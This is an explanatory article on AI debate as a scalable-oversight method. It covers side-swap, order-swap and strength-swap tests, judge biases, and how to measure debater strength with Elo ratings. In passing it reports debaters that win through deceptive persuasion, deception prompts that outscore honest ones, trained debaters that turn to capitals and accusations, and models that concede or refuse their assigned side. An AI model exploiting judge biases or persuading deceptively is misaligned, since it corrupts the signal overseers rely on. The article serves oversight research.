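# Side-Swap and Strength-Swap Tests for AI Debate: Does the Verdict Follow the Position or the Debater?

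## AI debate and the problem of judging it without an answer key

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to keep supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

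*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate to address a limit of ordinary human feedback. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognize a good one, so a developer can train the robot on that person's ratings. But some answers are too hard to rate because they may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. The paper proposed training a second model to point out the flaw, letting the first model reply, and continuing until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

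### The game and its premise

In the basic game both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This exchange covers only one of many possible lines of argument, but the hope is that one is enough if both agents are strong, since each will have chosen the moves most likely to win.

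The case for debate depends on the three researchers' premise that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and models that train by debating each other should become more honest. But two people can disagree over a question of values without either of them lying. Debates on such questions need a further assumption that is looser and less obvious, something like "a worse position is harder to defend than to attack."

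In the original version of the game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experimenters instead assigned each debater an answer to defend, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. All the tests described below depend on this assignment, because experimenters can swap only the positions they have assigned.

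### One debate from assignment to verdict

Two AI systems might debate which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, an example from Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Suppose a government wants to admit more skilled workers. Position X is a points system, which scores applicants on education, age and language. Position Y is employer sponsorship, which admits anyone with a suitable job offer.

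The experimenter assigns X to debater A and Y to debater B. Under the rules Khan and colleagues used, the two receive nearly identical prompts, which contain the game's rules, the assigned answer and the transcript so far. They write their speeches for each round at the same time, so neither can reply to the other until the next round. In the first round, A might argue that a points system selects for skills that outlast any single job, while B might argue that employers know better than a ministry which skills are scarce. In the second, A might object that sponsored workers who cannot leave their employer have little power to bargain, and B might answer that points systems admit engineers who end up driving taxis. The debate stops after the third round. Each speech is limited to 150 words, so the judge has at most 900 words to read.

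The judge picks the points system. The experimenter records the verdict as "X" rather than "A won" because the debaters will later swap positions.

So far she has learned very little about immigration policy, because she cannot tell from a single debate why X won. X may have won because the case for it is better, because A is the better debater, because A's speeches came first on the page, or because the judge already favoured points systems.

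### Why researchers score debate by accuracy

Debate is simple to score on factual questions. The experimenter chooses questions whose answers she knows and the judge does not, then calculates the share on which the judge reaches the correct answer. This share, called judge accuracy, is the usual score for a debate protocol.

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles because correctness is easiest to measure there. Because a judge may already know some answers, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked their judges for an answer before and after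 the debate and compared the two.

This score is available only where debate is least needed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on how to test debate with human participants, explains why. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train their models on it directly. But without one, nobody can check whether the debate produced the right answer. The essay recommends starting with verifiable questions and working up to value-laden ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) took the first of these steps by training models by debate on mathematics problems and using the answer key only for evaluation. Their list of the tasks that most need methods like debate includes "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs", but whether success on mathematics carries over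 to such tasks is an open question.

An answer key can be missing for different reasons. On a moral dilemma, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the debaters have no more access to a correct answer than the judge has. On a question of strategy, such as whether a company should enter a market now or wait a year, people can see at most how the chosen option turned out, not what would have followed from the other. Researchers could in principle answer the factual parts of the immigration question, such as what happens to wages and how many sponsored workers change jobs, but data can't determine how much weight a migrant's gains should carry against the interests of people already in the country.

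Philosophers would dispute whether the mixed question has a correct answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes the view that it can be meaningful to speak of one, namely the answer a person would give in reflective equilibrium, after removing her biases, acquiring all the relevant knowledge and thinking for as long as she liked. The essay also doubts that this concept is well defined for actual people, and a sceptic might say that there is only the judge's preference. An experimenter can test a debate without settling this. Either way, she has no answer key to mark the verdict against, and it would be disturbing if the recommended immigration policy depended on which model was assigned which side.

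### The better case or the better advocate

That dependence is the worry behind the tests. In their original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues noted that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie in ways the opponent cannot refute, so they wanted the two agents to be roughly equal in strength. Kovařík and Carey warn that on a question like immigration policy, misleading arguments may let "a compelling lie" defeat the correct answer. Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, which may not always coincide with honesty, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted human verdicts on detective stories by changing how one side argued, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

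If a developer uses verdicts as a training signal, the damage compounds, because a judge who rewards skilled advocacy will train models to argue skillfully for whichever position they hold. The developer could detect this from falling accuracy if there were an answer key, but the immigration question has none, so the developer would see only confident verdicts.

### Testing without a key

Software testers have long checked programs without knowing the correct output. They change the input in a way that should leave the output the same, run the program again and compare the results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language models, calls this an invariance test. For example, a program that labels the mood of a sentence should give the same label after the tester replaces one place name with another. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, as long as she is sure that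 the place name doesn't affect it.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example closer to questions of judgment. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called back, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

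Changing which model argues for a position in a debate is like changing the name on a résumé in a hiring study. The merits of a points system stay the same when a different model argues for it, so a judge who responds to merits should reach the same verdict. But a different model may bring different arguments, which a judge ought to respond to, whereas an applicant's name has no bearing on the job. A changed verdict therefore needs more interpretation in a debate than in a hiring study.

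Experimenters can make three such changes:

- A **side swap** reruns the debate with the same question and the same two debaters, but exchanges their positions. B now argues for the points system and A for employer sponsorship.
- A **strength swap** takes the stronger advocate away from one position and gives it to the other. If A is stronger than B, a side swap does this automatically. An experimenter can also use one model, M, on both sides and give only one side some advantage, such as a research briefing, then rerun the debate with the briefing on the other side.
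- An **order swap** leaves every debater with its own position and changes only who speaks first, or whose speeches or label appear first in the transcript.

Applied to the immigration debate, they look like this:

| Run | Argues for X | Argues for Y | Appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | A | B | X |
| After a side swap | B | A | X |
| After an order swap | A | B | Y |
| Strength swap, first run | M with briefing | M without briefing | X |
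| Strength swap, second run | M without briefing | M with briefing | X |

A flip is a change in the winning position between two matched runs. Suppose that X, the points system, wins the original debate and Y, employer sponsorship, wins after the side swap. Debater A has then won both times, so the judge would look consistent if the experimenter recorded only which debater won. Recording the winning position reveals that the judge recommended a different policy in each run, even though only the debaters' sides had changed. If X wins both times, the judge has stayed with the points system despite the change of advocate.

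Order requires a separate swap because a side swap cannot hold everything else constant. In the table, position X still comes first after the side swap, so debater A moves from first to second.

### Measuring how strong a debater is

So far "stronger" has been an informal word. Khan and colleagues give it a definition that needs no answer key. They start from the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Taken alone, this number is unfair, since some answers are easier to defend than others. They therefore exchange the assignments, run the debates again and average the two win rates. The debater whose average is above one half is the more persuasive of the pair. (The side swap thus has a second use, as part of the measuring instrument.)

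Suppose A and B debate 100 questions and A wins 80. They then swap positions and debate all 100 again, and A wins 50. A has won 65 percent of the 200 debates, so A is stronger, but by much less than its 80 percent win rate in the first 100 would imply.

To compare more than two debaters, researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If d is A's rating minus B's, the predicted chance that A wins is

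P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings have an even chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated debater about a 64 percent chance, and a lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. Used in reverse, the formula converts A's 65 percent win rate into a lead of about 108 points, whereas the one-sided figure of 80 percent would have given about 241. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers can set any debater's rating to zero and measure the others relative to it. With many debaters, they hold a tournament and choose the ratings that best predict all the win rates together.

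Such a tournament consists of cross-play, in which different models debate each other. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues envisioned self-play as a training method, because a model that debates its own copy always has an opponent of matching strength. Khan and colleagues calculate judge accuracy from self-play debates, where a difference in strength between models cannot distort the score. A side swap reveals little in pure self-play, because the copies are identical and the results differ only by random variation between runs. The swap becomes informative in cross-play, or when the experimenter has deliberately made one copy stronger than the other.

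### Results belong to a setup

A debater's strength depends on the judge, and the result of a swap depends on both the judge and many features of the debate. Kovařík and Carey separate the features that a debate's designer cannot change, such as the state of the world, from those she can. She chooses the question, the permitted answers, the language the debaters may use, the rules about who may say what, when the debate ends, the checks available to the judge, and how the debaters earn their reward.

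Whether debate helps the judge depends partly on who is debating and who is judging. Elasky and colleagues tested the same form of debate on five pairings of debater and judge, and it helped the judge in three. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate after reading debates, while weaker AI models mostly did not. The format can matter as much as the participants. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the lying expert. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on another question, the organisers let judges interrupt, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but the misunderstanding in the first had nothing to do with the merits of the answer or the honesty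 of the expert defending it.

A careful report of a side swap on the immigration question would give the two policies as worded for the debaters, the two models and their instructions, the judge, and the number, length and order of the speeches. If the points system won both runs, that would show that this judge, reading these debaters in this format, chose it whichever debater defended it, but a different judge might decide differently on the same transcripts.

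## Swapping which debater argues which side

A side swap should change who argues for each position and, as far as possible, nothing else. For the immigration debate, an experimenter would proceed like this:

1. Write out the question and the two positions in the exact words that the debaters and the judge will see.
2. Choose debaters A and B, the judge, the number of rounds and the word limits. Write one prompt for both sides, with a blank where the position goes.
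3. Have A argue for the points system and B for employer sponsorship, show the transcript to the judge, and record whether X or Y won.
4. Restart both models so that they keep no memory of the debate. Give B the points system and A employer sponsorship, and have them write new speeches.
5. Show the new transcript to the same judge, also restarted.
6. Compare the two verdicts by position.

The single prompt in step 2 follows the advice of Khan and colleagues, who warn against writing a special prompt for the side with the wrong answer. A model tends to stop defending an answer when the prompt indicates that it is wrong, and differences in wording may give the judge clues unrelated to the case. Nobody could say which side of an immigration policy debate should get the special prompt, either.

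The restarts matter because arguing for a position can change what the arguer believes, at least in people. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, report on debating competitions that assigned sides at random in every round. Before a debate began, speakers for the proposition held factual beliefs about 7 points closer to it, on a 100-point scale, than speakers for the opposition. A person who has just argued for one side may therefore be less willing or able to defend the other. Human judges cannot forget the first debate either, so the experimenter needs a second group of people from the same pool.

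### New speeches or a new order

Researchers also use the word "swap" for an order swap, which takes much less work than a side swap because it requires no new speeches. They take a finished transcript, put the speeches for Y above the speeches for X, and show it to the judge again. The judge reads the same sentences, so a changed verdict can come only from placement, labels or chance.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes simultaneous debates from sequential ones, and this difference determines whether an experimenter can reorder a transcript. In a simultaneous debate, such as the immigration example, neither speech in a round answers the other, so either can come first. In a sequential debate, the second speaker has already read the first speaker's speech for that round. If B speaks second and writes "my opponent forgets that sponsored workers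 can change employers", moving that speech to the top makes the judge read B's rebuttal before the claim it rebuts.

For a sequential debate, the experimenter must run a new debate in which the other side opens. Carro and colleagues used both simultaneous and sequential debates in their 2025 experiments. For each question, every pairing of four models debated twice, which made 12 debates. The judge could read each simultaneous debate in both orders, which yielded 24 judgments per question. The sequential debates yielded only 12, and the researchers had to use what they call a "pseudo-swap", changing which model opened. A pseudo-swap changes the speeches as well as their order, so it is a noisier test than reordering the speeches in an existing transcript.

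### Judges that favour a place or a length

Language models acting as judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers could change a judge's verdict even when the arguments stayed the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of their judges, had the largest bias. GPT-4-Turbo was about as steady as the human judges, but it sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98 percent confident. To correct for this bias, they had the judge read every debate in both orders. The label "Debater A" always went with the first place, so this method balances out a preference for either but cannot show which one influenced the judge.

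*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that this bias was often greater in debate than in other oversight methods. Most of the newer evidence comes from simpler comparisons between two texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate differed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that chose the answer in one of the two places about 69 percent of the time. Frontier models generally did better, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 0.083.

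A small average gap can hide many changed verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, and the winner changed in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. Suppose a judge picks whichever summary is shown first, in both orders, on 12 percent of pairs, and whichever is shown second on another 12 percent. The two tendencies cancel, so its average bias is zero, but its verdict still depends on order in 24 percent of pairs.

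The bias also varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries. When the model chose the same place in both orders, it chose the later text 794 times and the earlier text once. Norman and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.041 for the same model on chatbot answers. An experimenter therefore can't pick a judge from a published ranking and assume that it will be neutral in a debate. Checking that the judge repeats its verdicts on the same transcript isn't enough either, because a judge that always picked the first place would repeat itself perfectly. Two of the judges in *Reliability without Validity* were both highly repeatable and strongly biased.

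*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked six small models to judge which of two texts students would find easier to read, and found order bias mostly on close pairs. If debates behave the same way, order bias will interfere most on questions where the two positions are nearly balanced, which are also the questions where a difference between debaters is most likely to decide the verdict.

Speech length can also bias the judge. Khan and colleagues instructed debaters to write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge rated the debaters with longer speeches as more persuasive. They then asked for 100 words and rejected speeches outside a range of 70 to 150. Judges seem to have improved since. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and winning for all 21 judges they tested. Still, a word limit is easy to impose, and a side swap doesn't protect against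 this bias. A wordy debater will be wordy on both sides, so the experimenter would mistake the judge's preference for length for a debater effect.

### The advantage of speaking last

Even a judge with no bias towards any place on the page can reach different verdicts depending on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey show this in a simplified model of debate. The debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from them but has patience for only a fixed number. One debater wants the judge's final estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. The result follows from a standard inequality, in which x is the choice of the debater who wants a high estimate, y is the choice of the opponent, and φ is the estimate that results:

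max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y).

On the left, the debater who wants a high estimate chooses first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent chooses first and the debater picks the best reply. Seeing the opponent's choice first can never hurt the debater, so the estimate on the right is at least as high.

Suppose each side in the immigration debate has time for one point, about either wages or job mobility. The judge ends up 40 percent confident that the points system is better if both sides raise the same subject, and 60 percent confident if they raise different ones. If the advocate of the points system speaks first, the opponent replies on the same subject and the judge ends at 40 percent, but if the advocate speaks second, it picks the other subject and the judge ends at 60 percent. The speaking order therefore changes the verdict, even though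 the judge treats each combination of points the same way in either order.

The advantage of speaking last disappears if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact without help from the other. Three 150-word speeches on immigration policy are far too short for that. Kovařík and Carey choose the opening speaker at random, which is fair on average, but one debater still speaks last in each debate.

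Carro and colleagues looked for this advantage in their sequential debates, where the second speaker could answer the first within each round and had the final word. Each pair of models debated 145 questions twice, once with each model opening, for a total of 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker's wins should follow a binomial distribution with n = 290 and p = 0.5, which has a mean of 145 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. A total of 163 wins would be significant at the 5 percent level. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker's wins were far into the upper tail of this distribution.

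The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 percent of the debates. A large gap in strength can hide an order effect. If o3 had won every debate, the second speaker would have won exactly half of them, because each model spoke second once per question.

In other formats the first speaker has the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that spoke in turn and settled the answer by majority vote. The strong model had more influence on the final answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but this lean had mostly faded by the closing remarks.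 Neither experiment used a separate judge, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a judged debate, but they make it unsafe to assume its direction.

### Crossing the debaters with the order

The remedy is to run all four combinations of the two debater assignments and two orders. The last three columns of the table give the verdicts of three imaginary judges, each of whom considers only one factor.

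| Cell | Argues for X | Argues for Y | Opens | Judge who always prefers X | Judge who always prefers A | Judge who always prefers the opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | A | B | Y | X | X | Y |
| 3 | B | A | X | X | Y | X |
| 4 | B | A | Y | X | Y | Y |

Each judge produces a different pattern over the four cells. Real judges mix these preferences, and estimating the mixture takes a statistical model. The estimate is possible because the design is balanced. Each debater argues each position twice, and each position and each debater opens twice. Simultaneous debates need only two sets of speeches, since cells 1 and 2 can share a transcript, as can cells 3 and 4. Sequential debates need four.

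Suppose the experimenter follows the convention that the PRO side opens and treats the points system as PRO, so she runs only cells 1 and 3. A judge who simply prefers the opener picks the points system both times, as would a judge convinced by the case for it, while a judge who prefers the last speaker picks employer sponsorship both times. Either way, the experimenter sees a stable verdict and may mistake it for a position effect. If she instead lets A open every debate, she runs only cells 1 and 4, and a judge who prefers the opener picks A both times, which looks like a debater effect.

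In the human debating format that Schwardmann and colleagues describe, the proposition gives the first of eight speeches and the opposition gives the last. Randomly assigning sides evens out differences between the debaters, but the proposition's win rate still reflects both the merits of the motion and the effect of speaking first.

The sequential debates of Carro and colleagues did not fill all four cells either. The opening model chose which position to defend, and the other model defended the remaining one. The second model then chose a position and opened a new debate. When both models chose X, the models swapped sides and X opened both debates, as in cells 1 and 3. When they chose differently, each model defended the same position in both debates and only the order changed, as in cells 1 and 2.

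This weakens the second-speaker result somewhat. Before choosing a position, the opening model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often chose the position that such a judge would like. But the actual judge had no instructions to hold those views. Openers may therefore have often defended the position that the actual judge found less convincing. If so, part of the second speaker's advantage came from the position it argued, not from speaking second. The coin-toss comparison also assumes that the two debates on each question were independent, which they were not. An advantage for the last speaker remains plausible, but its size is uncertain. Carro and colleagues nevertheless used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 experiments because of this result.

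A similar problem affects the evidence from human judges. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the same side always opened a given story, so this compares two stories with two others. The researchers consider the comparison free of confounding because the side accusing the culprit opened in half of the stories, but difficulty varied widely between stories, with accuracy ranging from 29 to 72 percent among judges who explained their choice. The gap could come from a first-speaker advantage or from two of the stories being easier. To find out which, the researchers would need to run each story again with the other side opening.

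### Copies of the same model

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), two copies of a model debated questions on which people have no consensus, and a third copy judged the arguments in both orders and averaged the scores. Swapping sides in self-play leaves each position with the same model, so the verdict can flip only by chance or because the order changed. For instance, if copy A speaks first in both debates, the position it defended before the swap is argued second after it.

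Chance alone can cause many flips. Suppose a judge picks X in 70 percent of repeated debates between two copies of the same model. The probability that two such debates end differently is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. If the judge picks X 90 percent of the time, the probability is still 18 percent.

Swapping sides between two copies of the same model is a useful control. If a side swap changes the winner on 45 percent of questions when the debaters are different models and on 42 percent when they are copies, there is hardly any sign of a debater effect. A single flip on the immigration question would also prove little, because even copies often produce one. The experimenter should therefore run each cell several times and compare how often X wins.

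### Debaters that will not argue their side

A side swap requires both models to argue for either position, and sometimes they won't. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards honesty. They reduced concessions by choosing wrong answers with some support in the story, repeating the assigned answer in later prompts, and explicitly telling the debaters not to concede. In a related setup with a single advocate, rewording a small part of the prompt led to concessions on an extra 3 percent of questions. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument. The 2025 prompts from Carro and colleagues forbade conceding.

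On moral and political questions, a model may be reluctant to defend one position but not the other. If both models have had similar training and neither will argue properly for Y, X wins in all four cells. The verdict looks completely stable, but the judge has never read a real case for Y. If only A gives up when defending Y, B may win both debates, the first by defending Y on the merits and the second, in which it defends X, because A concedes. The experimenter would conclude that B is the stronger debater, even though A failed at only one position.

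A debater can also soften its position without conceding. Told to defend employer sponsorship, A might propose that employers may sponsor anyone who passes a points test. A verdict for Y would then favour a compromise found in neither original position. Carro and colleagues worried in their 2026 experiments that debaters trained to be truthful would use ambiguous wording to converge on a shared view, so they required each debater to follow a line of reasoning that fitted a broader stance. For instance, a debater defending a false claim about US policy on supersonic airliners had to argue consistently with the claim that such aircraft had never existed.

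A model may not fully defend its assigned position even when the prompt tells it to, so someone has to read the transcripts. One check is to ask a reader who does not know the assignments which position each speech defends. The experimenter can then count refusals, concessions and softened positions separately for each model and each position. Discarding the failed debates is risky because it leaves only the questions on which both models were willing to argue both sides, and those may be less contentious. An experimenter who does discard a debate also has to discard or rerun the matching cells to keep the design balanced.

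## Varying and swapping debater strength

Debaters A and B differ not only in strength but also in style, in what they know and in what they believe about immigration, and a side swap exchanges all of these at once. If the points system wins when A defends it and loses when B does, A may be the better debater. But A may also know more about how points systems have worked in practice, write in a way the judge likes, or find the case for such systems easier to believe.

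The judge may also favour one model's text because it resembles the judge's own. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, two judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested. The researchers speculate that the judges preferred text from their own model family. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this preference in their tournament, but a cautious experimenter would still pick a judge unrelated to either debater.

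The mixture is harmless for some purposes. A government that wants to know whether its recommendation depends on which company's model argued which side should swap the companies' models. But if it wants to know whether persuasive skill can override the merits, it needs the purer strength swap, in which one model, M, argues both sides and only an extra resource moves from one side to the other.

### Ways to make one side stronger

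Best-of-N sampling comes closest to changing persuasiveness alone. The debater drafts N versions of a speech, and a preference model chooses the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, with a prompt similar to the judge's and no access to the story. Because the opponent was writing at the same time, they showed it each draft beside a placeholder reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." They kept the draft that made the preference model most confident in the debater's answer.

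Best-of-N doesn't change M's knowledge or beliefs, because M could have given any of the drafts as its speech anyway. But debaters with more drafts used more verified quotes from the story. Khan and colleagues also raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.4 for a single draft to 0.8 for 2 to 16 drafts. An experimenter who wants a clean comparison should use the same temperature on both sides. The chosen drafts also reflect the preferences of the model that chose them. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts finished fourth of 20 debaters when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

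In critique and refinement, a critic model comments on the draft, a preference model selects the most helpful comment, and the debater rewrites. This improved Khan and colleagues' debaters, but less than best-of-N did with the same number of model calls. It also tended to make speeches longer, and the critic can point out evidence that M missed. Debaters defending wrong answers conceded more often, because the critiques sometimes called for improvements that the story could not support. On the immigration question, a critic that found more fault with employer sponsorship than with the points system could strengthen M on one side and make it more likely to concede on the other.

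Letting debaters think in private notes before each speech also raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Examples of earlier debates did little for Claude 2.1, the only model that received them.

Training produces larger gaps but also changes the model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model on debates against itself, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. They saved copies, known as checkpoints, along the way. The final checkpoint beat the starting one in 82.5 percent of debates, a lead of about 269 Elo points. It also quoted 96 percent more words from the story, so swapping the two checkpoints would also swap how much evidence each position receives. The gap was not specific to the judge used in training, since win rates under a different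 judge had a 0.98 correlation with the original ones. Training can also change a debater's style. When Kenton and colleagues gave the opening debater a final rebuttal, it came to rely on bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

Prompts can also create a gap in strength between two debaters that use the same model. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, began with 35 prompts in seven families of strategy, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the remaining prompts. In one 20-generation run with a small model, the rationality prompts led until the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Swapping a strong deception prompt with a weak rationality prompt would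 change which debater is honest as well as which is stronger. Taking both prompts from the same family can reduce this problem.

The last method is to give the two debaters unequal access to evidence, such as a research briefing that only one of them receives. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both debaters had the story and only the judge lacked it. Unequal access between debaters could matter a great deal, because in 67 percent of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges decided wrongly, the debater defending the correct answer chose quotes poorly.

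But a briefing changes what the judge learns about immigration, and the judge should respond to that. So if the verdict flips when the briefing changes sides, that is weaker evidence of a fault in the judge than if it flips when the extra drafts change sides. The briefing must also be about equally useful to both positions. If it consists mostly of statistics that favour points systems, it will help X's advocate more than Y's.

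### Four combinations of strong and weak

A strength swap produces two kinds of debate, one with the stronger advocate on X and one with the stronger advocate on Y. The experimenter can add debates in which both advocates have the extra resource and others in which neither does. The table shows the percentage of debates that X wins in three imaginary cases, with speaking order balanced in every row.

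| X's advocate | Y's advocate | Only the position matters | Only strength matters | The best case for Y is hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Strong | Weak | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Weak | Strong | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| Weak | Weak | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The strong/strong debates, with two capable and evenly matched agents, are closest to what was envisioned by Khan and colleagues and in the original debate proposal. An experimenter who had to act on only one row should use this one. The two mixed rows show how far a mismatch in strength can move the verdict from the strong/strong result. The weak/weak debates are also evenly matched, so comparing them with the strong/strong debates shows whether better advocacy on both sides changes the outcome.

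The last two columns are hard to tell apart from the mixed rows alone, since the stronger advocate wins easily in both. They differ in the even rows. When only strength matters, even contests are a toss-up at either level, but in the last column X wins most debates between weak advocates and Y wins most debates between strong ones. Perhaps the best argument for employer sponsorship is a subtle point about how quickly employers notice shortages, and M makes it in only one draft out of 16. In that case, the judge who changes her mind is responding to a real consideration. But a bad argument that is hard to find and even harder to rebut could produce the same numbers, so somebody has to read the speeches to tell which kind of argument changed the verdict.

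The same design works for two different models. If A is stronger than B, the even rows are self-play debates (A against A and B against B), and the mixed rows are the two halves of an ordinary side swap. With two speaking orders, the full design has eight conditions, so 20 repetitions of each would require 160 judgments per question.

### Widening the gap until the verdict flips

Testing only one strength gap shows whether that gap can overturn a verdict, but a graded design measures how large the gap must be. The experimenter starts with equal advocates and sees which position wins more often. She then gives the advocate for the other position increasing help, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 drafts, and records how often that position wins at each step.

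Suppose the points system wins 70 percent of debates between equals, 57 percent when the opposing debater is 100 Elo points stronger, and 42 percent when the gap is 200. Its win rate falls to 50 percent at a gap of roughly 150 points, which is the flip threshold. The verdict is fairly safe from differences in strength if the models that might realistically argue the question differ by 40 points, but not if they differ by 300.

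The experimenter may be unable to create a large enough strength gap to reach the threshold. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat the same model with one draft 77 percent of the time, a lead of about 214 points. But GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts beat itself with four only 53 percent of the time, a lead of about 24 points, and 32 drafts were no better than 16. With a debater like GPT-4-Turbo, she could report only that the threshold is above the largest gap she created. These models are from 2023, and the effect of extra drafts may be different for current ones.

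She could widen the gap by making the weaker advocate worse. Reedi and colleagues bred a family of inept prompts by keeping the losers in each generation, and the prompts' ratings kept falling. But an inept advocate for the points system gives the judge no real case to consider, so a flip would show only that a position can lose when nobody defends it properly. Using a weaker model is less artificial, but it brings back all the other differences between models. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight in 82 percent of debates, a gap of about 262 rating points.

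Small differences in debater strength also take many debates to measure. With 100 independent debates near an even split, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of going from four drafts to 16 with GPT-4-Turbo. With a fixed number of debates, it is better to test a few widely spaced strength levels than many close together.

### Measuring the gap without an answer key

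To know how large a gap is, the experimenter can use Khan and colleagues' side-averaged win rate. When A argues for the first of two answers to each of N questions and B for the second, the share of verdicts for the first answer before judge J is

ω(A, B, J) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁},

where qᵢ is question i, aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂ are its answers, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the judge picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The debaters then exchange answers. A's side-averaged win rate is

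ω̄_A = ½ [ω(A, B, J) + 1 − ω(B, A, J)].

The second part is 1 − ω because, after the debaters swap sides, A wins whenever the judge rejects the first answer. The Elo formula then converts this win rate into A's Elo rating lead over B.

With more than two debaters, no set of ratings will match every result exactly, so the researchers chose the ratings that minimised the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. They ran only 40 of the 190 possible pairings of their 20 debaters, using a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs debaters with similar records in each round.

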